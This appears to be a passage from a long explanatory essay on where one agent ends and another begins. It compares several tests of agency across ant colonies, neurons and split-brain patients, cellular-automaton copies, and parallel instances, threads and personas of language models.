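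Experience can also change what a colony prefers. In a study described in Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds*, 26 colonies first had to choose between nests that differed only in entrance size. When they later chose between a small entrance and a dark interior, 17 took the small entrance, compared with 10 before. Another 28 colonies had to choose by brightness, and the number that then preferred the dark nest rose from 16 to 19, which could easily be chance. *Experience‐dependent flexibility in collective decision‐making by house‐hunting ants* (2011) similarly found that familiarity with the available nests before a move could change a colony's choice.

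A change of this kind can be consistent. A person who has lived in a noisy flat, for example, may care more about quiet when choosing the next one. The colonies that switched pass the coherence test only if it allows a colony's preferences to depend on its history.

### Is the colony only a filter?

If the colony passes the coherence test and its members fail, the test draws the boundary around the colony and counts one agent. This is the reverse of the safety committee case, in which each member was consistent but the majority was not. It would also rule out any theory that requires a coherent agent to have coherent parts.

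Sasaki told National Geographic that a colony needs enough ants to "vote" for a nest before it moves, so one ant's poor choice does not mislead everyone. Voting can be very effective against random errors. If 101 ants each independently have a 60% chance of choosing the better nest, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a decoy gave each ant a 60% chance of choosing the worse nest, the majority would be wrong about 98% of the time. Sasaki and Pratt emphasise this difference because their colonies suppressed an error that ants on their own made systematically, which majority voting alone would not explain.

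A better version of the objection is that ants in a colony seldom make the error to begin with. A lone ant has to inspect several nests, but an ant in a colony typically knows only one, so it has nothing to compare it with. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, showed with a model that each ant needs only a threshold. The ant recruits others to a nest that meets the threshold and otherwise keeps searching.

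Data from radio-tagged rock ants fit this rule. The University of Bristol's *How house-hunting ants choose the best home* (2009) reports that 41% of ants switched away from a poor nest, compared with 3% from a good one. If ants kept switching between the two nests at these rates, about 93% would end up in the good one, though no ant had compared the two.

The same rule explains why a decoy may not change the balance between the other two nests. Suppose an ant is equally likely to find each nest, and accepts the dark one or the bright one 40% of the time but the decoy only 10% of the time. Without the decoy, equal numbers of ants settle in the dark and bright nests. Adding it makes the ratio of dark to bright to decoy four to four to one. The decoy draws equally from the other two nests because each ant judges a nest without reference to the others. Recruitment could still upset this balance,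 as Nicolis and colleagues' model predicts.

*Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) reports a related mechanism in another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*. Each worker accepts a nest if its score meets her threshold and otherwise rejects it, and thresholds differ between workers. If five workers have thresholds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a nest that scores 4 gets four votes and one that scores 2 gets two. The colony can therefore rank the nests, although no worker ranks them.

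This explanation weakens the claim that the colony passes a test its members fail, because the ants that failed were alone and had seen several nests, so they were not acting as members. The same ants might choose quite consistently in a colony, where each has only one nest to judge. Pratt, Sasaki and Shaffer (2010), in *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies*, likewise report that a single worker can make the colony's decision if it sees all the options, but is more prone to systematic errors.

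However, the objection does not show that the colony fails the coherence test, which requires only that choices fit one set of preferences, however they come about. The decoy experiments are evidence that the colony's choices do. The result for single ants is weaker evidence that they aren't agents, because people also fall for decoys and we still consider people agents.

### The other tests

The results of the other tests depend more on how the colony decides. If every ant's threshold is fixed, the colony fails the causal abstraction test for the same reason as the office of clerks who follow a rulebook.

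The causal adaptation test gives the same result. Suppose dark nests began to flood. Ants with fixed thresholds would keep choosing them, and only evolution could produce colonies that avoided them. Colonies that could learn to prefer bright nests would pass the test. The 26 colonies that gave more weight to entrance size after experience show that some learning is possible, but not that it depends on how well a nest has served the colony. If the ants did adapt and all pursued only the colony's survival, the colouring rule would merge them into one agent, as it did with the human and the robot.

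The result of the prediction test depends largely on which behavior is recorded. The goal of finding the best available nest is a short way to predict where a colony will settle, but it is little help in predicting which ant will visit which site. The threshold rule predicts those visits better. A Markov blanket can surround one ant or the colony, but scouts move in response to what they find, so no fixed region reliably encloses either.

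| Test | Where the agent ends | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Information test, two bits, organismal | Around B and around the pair | Two individuals over one step, three over two steps |
| Information test, two bits, colonial | Around A, around B and around the pair | Three individuals |
| Information test, ants and colony | Around any group whose past predicts its future | No definite number without a cost on size |
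| Coherence test, decoy experiments | Around the colony | One, since isolated ants fail |
| Causal adaptation test | Around the colony, if the ants adapt and share one goal | One, or none if their thresholds are fixed |
| Causal abstraction test | Around the colony, if a single decision-maker can represent it | One, or none if the ants' thresholds are fixed |
| Prediction test | Around the colony if the record shows only where it settles, otherwise unclear | One, or no clear answer |
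| Markov blanket | Around an ant or the colony | No number |

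## Neurons within a brain

Integrated information theory is a theory of consciousness, not of agency. It aims to identify which physical systems have experiences, and its calculations don't involve goals. It is relevant here because of its exclusion rule and because its proponents connect it to action. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) argue that only the entities the theory identifies can properly cause anything. They call such an entity an autonomous agent when it has effects outside itself. On their account, an agent acts when you raise your hand to ask a question, because the causes start in the part of your brain that supports the decision. No agent acts if a burst of activity in your spinal cord lifts your hand while you are deeply asleep.

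### Scoring a candidate

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, describe a system as a set of units that change state step by step. To score a candidate, one holds every unit outside it in its present state and finds the next state that the candidate does most to bring about. One then cuts some of the connections inside the candidate, replacing the signals they carry with random noise. If the next state had probability p before the cut and p_cut after it, the loss is

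φ = p × log₂(p / p_cut).

A similar calculation runs backwards from the present state to its most likely cause, and the smaller of the two losses is used. A candidate can be cut in many ways, and its score is the loss at its weakest cut. Cuts of different sizes are compared by dividing each loss by the number of possible connections that the cut severs.

Suppose two units, A and B, are both on. At each step, A copies B without error, and B copies A correctly nine times in ten.

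| Signal cut | Chance that both stay on | Loss | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | | |
| From B to A | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| From A to B | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.25 | 1.66 | 0.83 |

The weakest cut is the one from A to B, so the pair scores 0.76. The backward calculation gives the same figure. A alone scores zero because, as long as B stays on, A will come on next whatever its current state. B alone also scores zero, so the pair is the only entity under the theory.

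### The exclusion rule

Several overlapping candidates often score above zero. In a three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, one pair scores 0.17, all three units together score 0.13, and one member of the pair scores 0.06 alone. The exclusion rule keeps the pair and discards every candidate that overlaps it. The search then repeats among the remaining units.

In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) apply the whole procedure to eight units. Five of them, A to E, form a loop of strong connections with weaker links across it. F responds mainly to itself, and G and H respond mainly to each other, with a lot of noise.

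| Round | Candidates left | Winner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | F | 0.49 |
| 2 | 127 | A, B, C, D and E | 0.12 |
| 3 | 3 | G and H | 0.06 |

This yields three entities that share no units and together include every unit in the system. The five-unit loop scores higher than any smaller piece of it because each smaller piece can be cut without crossing a strong connection. Adding F, G or H to the loop would create a new weak point. A single unit has the highest score, so a high score does not require a large or complicated entity.

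If two overlapping candidates tie for the highest score, they exclude each other and the next-best candidate counts as an entity instead. In the toy system with parts a, b and c, ab has the highest score, 5, and c is left as a second entity. If bc also scored 5, neither pair would count, and abc, which scores 3, would be the only entity.

The theory sets the grain in the same way. The units could be proteins, neurons or groups of neurons, and a step could last a millisecond or a minute. The right combination is the one that gives the entity the highest score, as long as each unit is more integrated than any of its own parts. The modeller must therefore search through every grain as well as every candidate, whereas the causal adaptation test requires choosing the grain in advance.

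Nobody can carry out this search on a brain. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, puts the limit of exact calculation at roughly a dozen units. Larger systems require a proof, and Mayeux gives one for a ring of on-off units. Each unit turns on when, of itself and its next two neighbours, an odd number are on. If the ring has at least eight units and their number is not a multiple of three, the whole ring scores above 4 and every part of it scores below 4. A ring of a million such units is therefore a single entity, though it has no obvious goal.

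### Why the neurons do not count

Tononi and colleagues expect the highest score in a waking human brain to belong to a set of neurons mostly towards the back of the cortex. If they are right, the neurons in this set do not count as entities in addition to the person. The whole brain and the body do not count either, because both contain the set and score lower. The boundary therefore lies well inside the skull and excludes the motor neurons that carry out a decision. The remaining regions, such as the cerebellum, break up into many tiny entities, which Tononi and colleagues call "dust".

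The rule also excludes groups whose members score higher than the group does. A firm cannot be an entity as long as its employees are, so a firm and its N employees cannot count as N + 1 entities, as they can under List and Pettit's conditions.

This reverses the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's argument that if the activity of neurons is enough to cause an action, a higher-level cause such as a decision contributes nothing. Tononi and colleagues agree that the person and the neurons cannot both be the cause, but they conclude that the person is the cause. The causal abstraction test accepts models at both levels, so it does not require this choice. Tononi and colleagues have to choose because they hold, based on their theory of consciousness, that only what exists for itself can cause anything. Someone who rejects that theory has little reason to apply the exclusion rule to agents.

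Under Tononi and colleagues' definition of an agent, behaviour alone does not show how many agents a system contains. Albantakis and colleagues describe three small devices that each open a gate after counting eight coins. The devices respond identically to every input, but two are single entities and the third splits into two, because one of its units sends signals to the others and receives none back. They also note that a system with only one-way connections can reproduce the behaviour of any system with loops and still have zero integrated information. A machine that did everything a person does might therefore not be an agent under this definition.

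### From two entities to one

Because only the winner counts, a small change in wiring can suddenly change the number of entities. Suppose two units are both on, and at each step each unit either copies the other or keeps its own state. Albantakis and colleagues' formulas give these scores:

| Chance of copying the other unit | Score of each unit alone | Score of the pair | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|
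| 35% | 0.42 | 0.38 | Two |
| 40% | 0.37 | 0.44 | One |

Somewhere between 35% and 40%, an arbitrarily small change merges two entities into one. The chance of each next state changes only gradually at that point, so the units' behaviour does not jump.

Albantakis and colleagues give a larger example, in which a network of six units forms a single entity. After a slight change to the wiring, the highest-scoring set is only four of the units, so those four form one entity and the other two form a second with a low score. The full set of six scores only slightly less than the four, and an outside observer would still see a highly integrated whole.

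They defend this by arguing that experience has a definite boundary. You see what is in front of you and nothing behind your head, so the physical basis of your experience must also include some units and leave out others. This is a reasonable argument for a sharp boundary around a mind, if you accept that experience is always definite. It does not carry over to agency, because two parts would go from being one agent to two even though they cooperate just as well as before.

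### Objections to a ban on nesting

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects to any rule that prevents one conscious being from containing another. If voters and institutions exchanged so much information during an election that the country's score rose just above that of any voter, the exclusion rule would make the country the only entity. Every voter would lose consciousness but continue to talk and vote as before. If only entities are agents, millions of agents would have become one. Whether a voter is conscious would also depend on what the rest of the country is doing.

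Ned Block had already used a similar thought experiment against Hilary Putnam's earlier ban on nesting. In it, tiny creatures build spaceships that behave exactly like elementary particles, and your body gradually replaces its ordinary matter with them. It is hard to believe that you would lose your mind because your parts now contained creatures with minds.

One reply is that nothing like Schwitzgebel's election will happen. Tononi and colleagues class societies with organs and rocks, as things that hold together well for an observer but contain something more integrated. People exchange far less information with each other than the parts of a brain do, so such an election is unlikely, but the rule still implies that the voters would lose consciousness if it occurred. Christof Koch, who works with Tononi, accepts the related consequence that two people whose brains were joined by enough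 artificial connections would at some point become a single mind.

Tononi and colleagues also defend the rule with a principle they call "no free existence", which they compare to conservation laws in physics. If a neuron supported both a small entity and a larger one, they argue, its causal power would be multiplied for nothing. But we can count both a part and a whole without doubling anything. A soldier's weight is part of the platoon's weight, and we can state both as long as we don't add them together. The definiteness of experience does not rule out nesting either. It may show that I have only one experience at a time, but something else could still have an experience that depends on some of my neurons.

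### Neurons as controllers

Other tests may count a single neuron as an agent. *The neuron as a direct data-driven controller* (Moore, Genkin and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a neuron acts to steer its surroundings towards a desired state. Those surroundings include the neurons it connects to and, through the body, the outside world. The signals that come back give the neuron feedback on how well it is steering them.

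In their simplest model, x is the state of the surroundings, u is the neuron's output, and the target is x = 0:

next x = a × x + b × u.

The neuron sets u = w × x, where w is the strength of its input connection. If there is no penalty on output, the best choice is w = −a/b, because it brings x to zero in one step. For example, if a is 1.2 and b is 0.5, the best w is −2.4. If the effect of the neuron's output reversed, so that b became −0.5, the best w would be +2.4. The neuron can compute the best w from a record of its past inputs and outputs, without being given a or b.

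A neuron that does this passes the causal adaptation test, because b is the effect of its actions and w is its policy. In simulations, Moore and colleagues changed a and b after 25 steps, and the model neuron failed to adapt. Its output had always been the same multiple of its input, so it was impossible to tell from the record which changes the neuron had caused. When the researchers added a little random noise to the output, the neuron found the new best value. Because it can change its policy, the neuron is a better candidate for agency than a thermostat, whose rule is fixed.

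The evidence that real neurons work this way is indirect. Moore and colleagues reanalysed recordings from flies, mice, rats and salamanders, and found that the effect of a neuron's recent firing on its next output changes with the kind of input it receives. Theories in which neurons only encode or predict their inputs do not explain this. The model also explains why neurons fire at precisely repeatable times in response to a varying injected current but not a constant one, which gives them too little to learn from. Moore and colleagues call each finding circumstantial but consider them strong support together.

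In the reanalysed recordings, however, experimenters had broken the feedback loop, so the neurons' outputs could not affect their inputs. The recordings therefore cannot show whether a real neuron changes its policy when its actions have different effects. An experimenter could test this by making the injected current depend on the neuron's own firing and then reversing that dependence.

Moore and colleagues note that others have modelled the whole brain as a controller, and suggest that intermediate structures may be controllers too. This would give agents at several levels, but they leave open how neurons acting as controllers would interact. Dmitri Chklovskii, a co-author, said on a podcast from The Transmitter (2025) that how to go between levels is probably the most fascinating question in neuroscience, and that he had no answer.

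### Split brains

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Studying these split-brain patients could show whether changing the connections within a brain changes the number of agents.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic result. An experimenter shows a patient the word "hot" on the left, where only the right hemisphere sees it, and "dog" on the right, where only the left hemisphere does. The patient says "dog", because the left hemisphere controls speech, but draws a fire with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls. Neither response combines the two words into "hot dog".

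Roger Sperry, who led the early experiments, concluded that split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness. But according to the review *Split-Brain* (2020), they seem to behave like one person outside the laboratory and report feeling unchanged, although nobody has systematically observed their everyday behaviour. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) presents the puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true: each person has one mind that comes from one integrated brain, the operation produces two separate experiences, and patients' experience is largely unified.

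Tononi modelled the operation in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), an early version of the theory. In his model, one main entity spans both hemispheres before the cut. After the cut, each hemisphere is an entity, and a third, much weaker one includes both hemispheres and a deeper structure that sends signals to each. The current exclusion rule would remove the third entity because it overlaps two stronger ones, leaving two after surgery.

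Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic picture in 2017 with tests of two patients. Both could report, aloud or with either hand, whether an object was present anywhere in their field of view and roughly where it was. But they could not compare objects on opposite sides. The researchers concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) reached a similar conclusion from two experiments with one patient, who could combine information from the two sides deliberately but not automatically. Critics reply that one hemisphere may pick up cues from movements the other makes, such as a shift of the eyes, so two agents could give the same answers as one.

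In newer work, Bekir and colleagues studied how many fibres are needed to keep the hemispheres integrated. They gave four patients simple bedside tasks, such as naming an object by touch or pointing to the spot on one hand that matched where someone had touched the other. They diagnosed a disconnection if a patient succeeded when a task involved only one hemisphere but did no better than chance when it required both.

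| Patient | Fibres left in the corpus callosum | Months from surgery to first test | Disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm at the back | 70 | No |
| TJ | None | 34 | Yes |
| LJ | None | 26 | Yes |
| NR | None | 6 | Yes |

Textbook anatomy links the back of the corpus callosum with vision, so Bekir and colleagues expected BT to fail the tasks that involved touch and language, but BT passed them all. BT was the only such patient in the study and had also had the longest time to recover, so the study cannot show whether the remaining fibres were enough from the start or the brain gradually reorganised around them.

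Brain scans support the same conclusion. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025) uses scans from a new group of patients to argue that a small share of the fibres can sustain full integration. Lukas Volz, who also worked on the bedside study, reports that coordinated activity between the hemispheres largely broke down after a complete cut but survived when less than a centimetre of fibres remained. Some networks for sensation and movement still seemed integrated after a complete cut, according to an abstract from a Cognitive Neuroscience Society meeting.

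*New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), a news story from the University of California, Santa Barbara, claims that minimal connections can "unify consciousness". The tests show only that information from one hemisphere can guide responses by the other. Integrated information theory might even count two minds in BT, a patient who passes every test for one. The theory scores a system at its weakest cut, which in BT is probably the narrow bridge between two large, tightly connected halves. It would count two minds if the whole did not outscore each half, and that depends on connection strengths that nobody has measured.

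### The other tests

These studies do not apply the other tests of agency, but their results suggest some answers. On the prediction test, a two-agent model does better when an experimenter shows each hemisphere a different word, because it predicts that the mouth and the left hand will give different answers. In everyday life, both hemispheres see much the same things, so adding a second agent improves predictions little. The causal abstraction test would give a similar result. A single decision-maker who saw both words would report both, so patients with a complete cut fail the test for a single agent on this task, while BT has passed it on every comparable task so far.

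If each neuron steers its own inputs towards its own target, the colouring rule in the causal adaptation test returns one agent per neuron. A model neuron that always picks the best output for its target also passes the coherence test, but the person might pass it too. As with ants and colonies, the information test and Markov blankets give no definite count.

| Test | Where the agent ends | Number of agents |
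|---|---|---|
| Exclusion rule, waking brain | Around the highest-scoring set of neurons, probably towards the back of the cortex | One large entity and many tiny ones |
| Exclusion rule, complete cut | Around a set of neurons in each hemisphere | Two large entities, if the early model is right |
| Causal adaptation test | Around each neuron, if real neurons learn as the model does | One per neuron |
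| Causal abstraction test | Around the person, unless a complete cut separates the hemispheres | One, or none after a complete cut |
| Prediction test | Around each hemisphere when they receive different information after a complete cut, otherwise around the person | Two or one |
| Coherence test | Around a neuron or the person | No definite number |
| Information test | Around any group whose past predicts its future | No definite number |
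| Markov blanket | Around a neuron, a hemisphere or the brain | No number |

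## Copies of one program running in parallel

Two copies of a computer program may be identical, unlike the two halves of a brain, which an experimenter can tell apart because they receive different signals and control different hands. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, starts from the problem that no measure of the contents of two exact copies reveals that there are two, since anyone given one can write out the other. But changing one copy need not change the other, and Doubrovinski uses this to count them.

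The paper is about cellular automata such as the Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid follows the same fixed rule. Under Doubrovinski's direction, the AI model Claude formulated the definitions and proved the results.

### Disturbing one copy

Choose a region of the grid at one moment and another region at a later moment. Replace the contents of the earlier region with each possible pattern in turn, leave everything outside it as it was, and look at what appears in the later region. The earlier region transmits to the later one at level k if two conditions hold:

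- Given the rule, the earlier region and its surroundings, a program of at most k bits can locate the later region.
- For at least three quarters of the replacements, a program of at most k bits can work out from the later contents which replacement the experimenter used.

The earlier region is separated from the later one at level k if, for at least three quarters of the replacements, the later contents carry at most k bits of information about the replacement.

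The three-quarters threshold ensures that no pair of regions can receive both verdicts. If a pair did, at least half of the replacements would satisfy both conditions. More than half of all patterns are almost impossible to compress, so at least one of those replacements would be such a pattern. The later region would then contain nearly all of that pattern's information and also at most k bits of it, which is impossible if the pattern has much more than 2k bits. A pair can still receive neither verdict if about half of the information gets through.

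A lineage is a sequence of regions, one for each step. The contents change by at most k bits from one step to the next, and each region transmits to all the later ones. Two lineages belong to the same individual at a given time if they occupy the same region or if one transmits to the other, directly or through other lineages.

Doubrovinski proves that watching a system cannot replace these experiments. Two systems can each contain the same pattern at two places, A and B. In the first system, no cell ever changes. In the second, each cell has a part that stays in place and a part that moves one cell to the right at every step. The moving parts all start at zero, so nothing seems to move and the two systems have identical histories. But if an experimenter fills in the moving parts at A, the new values later arrive at B. The copies are therefore separate only in the first system. A test that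 uses only the recorded history, as the prediction test does, must return the same result for both.

Knowing which disturbances have some effect is not enough either. A pattern of eight-bit cells might move across the grid intact, or it might keep only one bit per cell as it moves. Disturbances reach the same places in both cases, but only the intact pattern carries them forward in full.

### Four individuals from one

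Under the parity rule, a cell on a square grid is on at the next step if an odd number of its four neighbours are on now. If only one cell is on, its four neighbours turn on at the next step and it turns off. One step later, the cells that had two or four neighbours on are off, and only four cells are on, one on each side of the starting cell and two cells away from it.

From a square of side q containing any pattern, we can follow four squares of the same size that move outwards, one cell per step. Each square always contains enough information to recover the original pattern. In the eastern square, the outermost column depends only on the outermost column of the original, the next depends only on the outer two, and so on, so we can recover the original column by column, working inwards. No disturbance travels faster than the squares, which move one cell per step, so after q steps a disturbance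 in one square can never reach another.

So by time q, the parent has become four individuals. For example, a pattern 32 cells wide splits by step 32, and each square contains an exact copy of it at that step and at every later power of two. At other times the squares may hold scrambled versions, but these are still the same four individuals. The count holds for thresholds from a fixed constant up to nearly q² bits, the amount of information in the parent. For this pattern, q² is 1,024 bits. A very small pattern might leave no suitable threshold.

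The theorem follows four squares that Doubrovinski chose in advance, but other regions also contain the parent's information. For example, half of the eastern square combined with the complementary half of the western one is as large as the parent and determines it exactly. Doubrovinski rules out such "chimeras" by requiring a region to be connected and about as small as possible. When the time step is a large enough power of two, every region that meets these conditions lies mostly in one of the four squares. At other times there may be more candidates. For patterns four cells wide, a computer search found exactly four squares that determine the parent at most of the time steps tested, but sixteen at steps 12 and 20. It remains a conjecture that the count among all suitable regions is always four from time q onwards.

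These patterns have no goals, so the theorem counts individuals rather than agents. The same conditions can apply to programs that do have goals, though Doubrovinski doesn't apply them that way. If editing a chatbot's memory on one server changes nothing in its copy on another, the two are separate, but they may not be if they constantly read each other's notes.

The approach also bears on which of two copies is the original, a problem that *How to Count AIs* raises for AI systems. Doubrovinski discusses the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one and then build a second ship from the old planks. A disturbance to the ship before the work starts would affect both later ships, while a disturbance to either ship afterwards would affect only that ship. One individual has become two, and on this account there is no further fact about which is the original.

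### One description for many copies

Compression strongly favours describing parallel copies as one policy with many instances, which matters for the prediction test. Suppose a program takes a million bits to write down, and 1,000 copies of it run on a network with about a million addresses. Each address takes 20 bits, so writing the program once and listing the copies' addresses takes 1,020,000 bits. Writing the program out for every copy would take about a billion.

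A description can state a policy once and still be about a thousand agents that follow it, so a single policy doesn't imply a single agent. As with the two triangles, the observer has to check whether the copies get in each other's way or make sacrifices for a common goal. The two-agent description of the triangles had to state two goals, but for copies a single statement such as "each robot wants to reach its own charger" is enough, which makes the many-agent hypothesis shorter.

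### One score or many

Under the causal adaptation test, N copies count as N agents if each pursues its own score, and as one agent if they all pursue a shared total. The same rule applies to a firm's salespeople.

The copies' goals can differ in this way even when their instructions are identically worded. *How to Count AIs* discusses indexical goals, which an agent regards as achieved only if that agent achieves them. For example, someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. "Maximise my score" is indexical, so giving it to N copies creates N different utilities, whereas giving them "Maximise the team's score" creates one.

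Both counts assume, as Kenton and colleagues' proof requires, that an experimenter can alter each copy's policy separately. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If all the copies share a single set of weights, any change to it alters every copy's policy at once, so the experimenter cannot hold copy 2's policy fixed to see how copy 1's responds.

A modeller could instead treat the weights as the only decision, like the blueprint in the thermometer example, and the training process and all the copies would then form one agent. But each server usually loads the weights into its own memory, where someone could alter them without affecting the other servers. Copies can also adapt to what they read while their weights stay fixed, so their policies can differ. A model that includes these separate changes yields N agents again, provided the copies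 have separate scores.

The training method can determine whether copies behave as one. Suppose two copies of a network with shared weights play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, and each gets its own score. If training tries out whole sets of weights and keeps the highest-scoring set, the copies will learn to cooperate, because any change to the weights changes both of them. The same network will learn to defect if training treats the other copy as part of the environment and rewards each move by the points it produced.

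### The prisoner's dilemma with a twin

Jørgensen and colleagues note that best response may be the wrong notion of rationality for agents that interact with copies of themselves. Decision theorists disagree about what should replace it, or whether anything should. In their standard example, two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma from separate rooms with the same information, and each wants only its own points. The payoffs here are the ones that the team reasoners faced:

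| This copy's points | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| This copy cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| This copy defects | 5 | 1 |

Causal decision theory judges an option by what it would cause. Neither copy can affect the other's move from its own room. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p, and defecting is worth

5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p.

Defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever p is. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and get 1 point each.

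Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, propose functional decision theory as an alternative. Under this theory, an agent should consider which output of its decision function would have the best results, given that the same function may run in several places. Here it runs in both rooms. Each copy gets 3 points if the output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect", so both cooperate.

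Evidential decision theory also favours cooperation, because each copy's move is evidence of the other's. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares reject this theory for treating spurious correlations as relevant to a decision. They argue that causal decision theory makes the opposite mistake and ignores some relevant correlations.

The argument for cooperation can hold even if the copies are imperfect. Suppose a fault occasionally flips the twin's move, so that the moves match with probability r. On the functional view, cooperating is worth 3r on average and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r. Cooperating is better if r is above 5/7, about 71%.

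### One function or two choosers

According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, the theory's supporters judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. Cooperators who meet their twins get 3 points, and defectors who meet theirs get 1.

A causal theorist can accept these figures and still defend defection. Cooperators do well because each faces a cooperating twin, and no copy can bring that about from its own room. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects. The causal theorist would agree with functional decision theory that a programmer should install a cooperative program in both rooms, because installing it causes both moves, but would reject the theory's advice that a copy should cooperate.

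A supporter of the functional view would reply that the 5 points were never available, since exact copies with the same information cannot make different moves. The causal theorist imagines changing one copy's move while the other's stays fixed, whereas the functional theorist imagines changing the function that produces both. Both changes are possible in actual programs, since a hardware fault can flip one move and an edit to the code before it is copied alters both. For counting purposes, the two copies can therefore be disturbed separately even though there is only one program to choose.

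Even if the twins follow functional decision theory, they do not always act like one agent with two bodies. Suppose each gets a point if they take different tasks and nothing if they take the same one. A single agent would send one body to each task. Exact copies with the same information always choose the same task and get nothing. If each can toss its own coin, each averages half a point. If the rooms are numbered, the twins can take different tasks every time, because one function can return the first task in room 1 and the second in room 2.

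The result of the causal abstraction test depends on what the single decision-maker in the simpler model controls. If it makes one decision that fixes both moves, the model correctly predicts what twins who follow functional decision theory will do, as long as nobody interferes with just one of them. If it can choose each move separately, the model wrongly predicts that the unnumbered twins will divide the tasks.

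Near-copies pose another problem for the functional view. A developer might compress a program to run on cheaper chips, after which it gives the same answer as the original in 99 cases out of 100. Whether the two versions compute one function or two depends on how much detail the description includes, and anyone applying the functional view has to settle that before working out what depends on the choice.

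### Models, conversations and characters

Companies now run many copies of each language model at once, so anyone counting agents has to decide what counts as one agent. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that users may feel they can recognise Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, without knowing whether simultaneous copies of it are different agents.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the main options for what to count as a mind, and the same units are candidates for agents. A physical instance is a piece of hardware that runs the model. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. A thread is a conversation that can continue even if a different model takes over. A persona is a coherent character that a model adopts, such as a helpful assistant.

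To see how far apart the counts can be, suppose a company runs two models on 1,000 servers, each server running one model. In an hour they handle 50,000 conversations, of which 5,000 switch once from the older model to the newer one. In another 100 conversations, the older model replaces its assistant persona with a second persona, the same one each time.

| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Model | 2 |
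| Physical instance | 1,000 |
| Thread | 50,000 |
| Virtual instance | 55,000 |
| Persona within one virtual instance | 55,100 |
| Persona within one model, across conversations | 3 |

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to threads, and describes them as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model because it is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation, and because it behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent character. He rejects the hardware because a single conversation may move between servers in New York, Texas and California, while one chip may process many conversations at once.

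Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, asks how many minds a cluster of chips would contain when it interweaves the computations for many conversations in this way. Shiller supposes that the computations for one conversation would be conscious if they ran alone. The cluster might then contain many minds, or at most one. Shiller finds both positions coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

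The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists through a conversation with a language model. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a new pass through the network for each token. According to Birch, only the transcript and the weights connect these passes, which is too little for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores intermediate results for each token and uses them in later passes. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links to earlier tokens.

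Beckmann and Butlin also tried changing the stored results. A conversation had led the model Qwen 3 32B to speak as though it were conscious, and when asked ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored results for its earlier replies towards the assistant persona, without changing the transcript, and the model called itself a language model all ten times.

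The experiment resembles Doubrovinski's disturbances. The change carried forward within one conversation but would not reach a copy of the model talking to someone else, which supports counting conversations separately. The experiment is weaker as a reply to Birch, because a server can normally delete the stored results and recompute them from the transcript and the weights. Those two may be all that the conversation needs to continue.

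Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an approach close to the prediction test. As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, the approach is to look for units whose behaviour fits a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Goldstein and Lederman choose instances, which they predict will be helpful, honest and harmless and will also pursue any goals in the prompt. Beckmann and Butlin argue that choosing personas would let us predict more, because a conversation can drift into a character with other desires even if nobody asks for one.

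But if a persona is a single mind wherever it appears, it can hold contradictory beliefs. One user may convince it that an event happened while another convinces it that the event did not. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. The comparison is imperfect, because a person can remember the earlier belief and correct it, while no information passes between the two conversations. The persona might still pass the coherence test, which concerns preferences, because acting on different information doesn't require different preferences.

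Estimates of the number of digital minds based on computing power still depend on what counts as one mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes past attempts that divide the total computing power by the amount one mind would need. With 10²⁴ calculations per second in total and 10¹³ per mind, there could be 100 billion minds at once. Counting every hundred conversations as one mind, instead of each conversation, would reduce the estimate to a billion.

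### Copies before the law

In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Goldstein and Peter Salib want to count AIs in a way that lets the law deter harmful behaviour. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, with Anna taking the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. If both are happy as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes. The law should then treat them as one agent and punish both. The colouring rule draws the same distinction between separate goals and a shared one.

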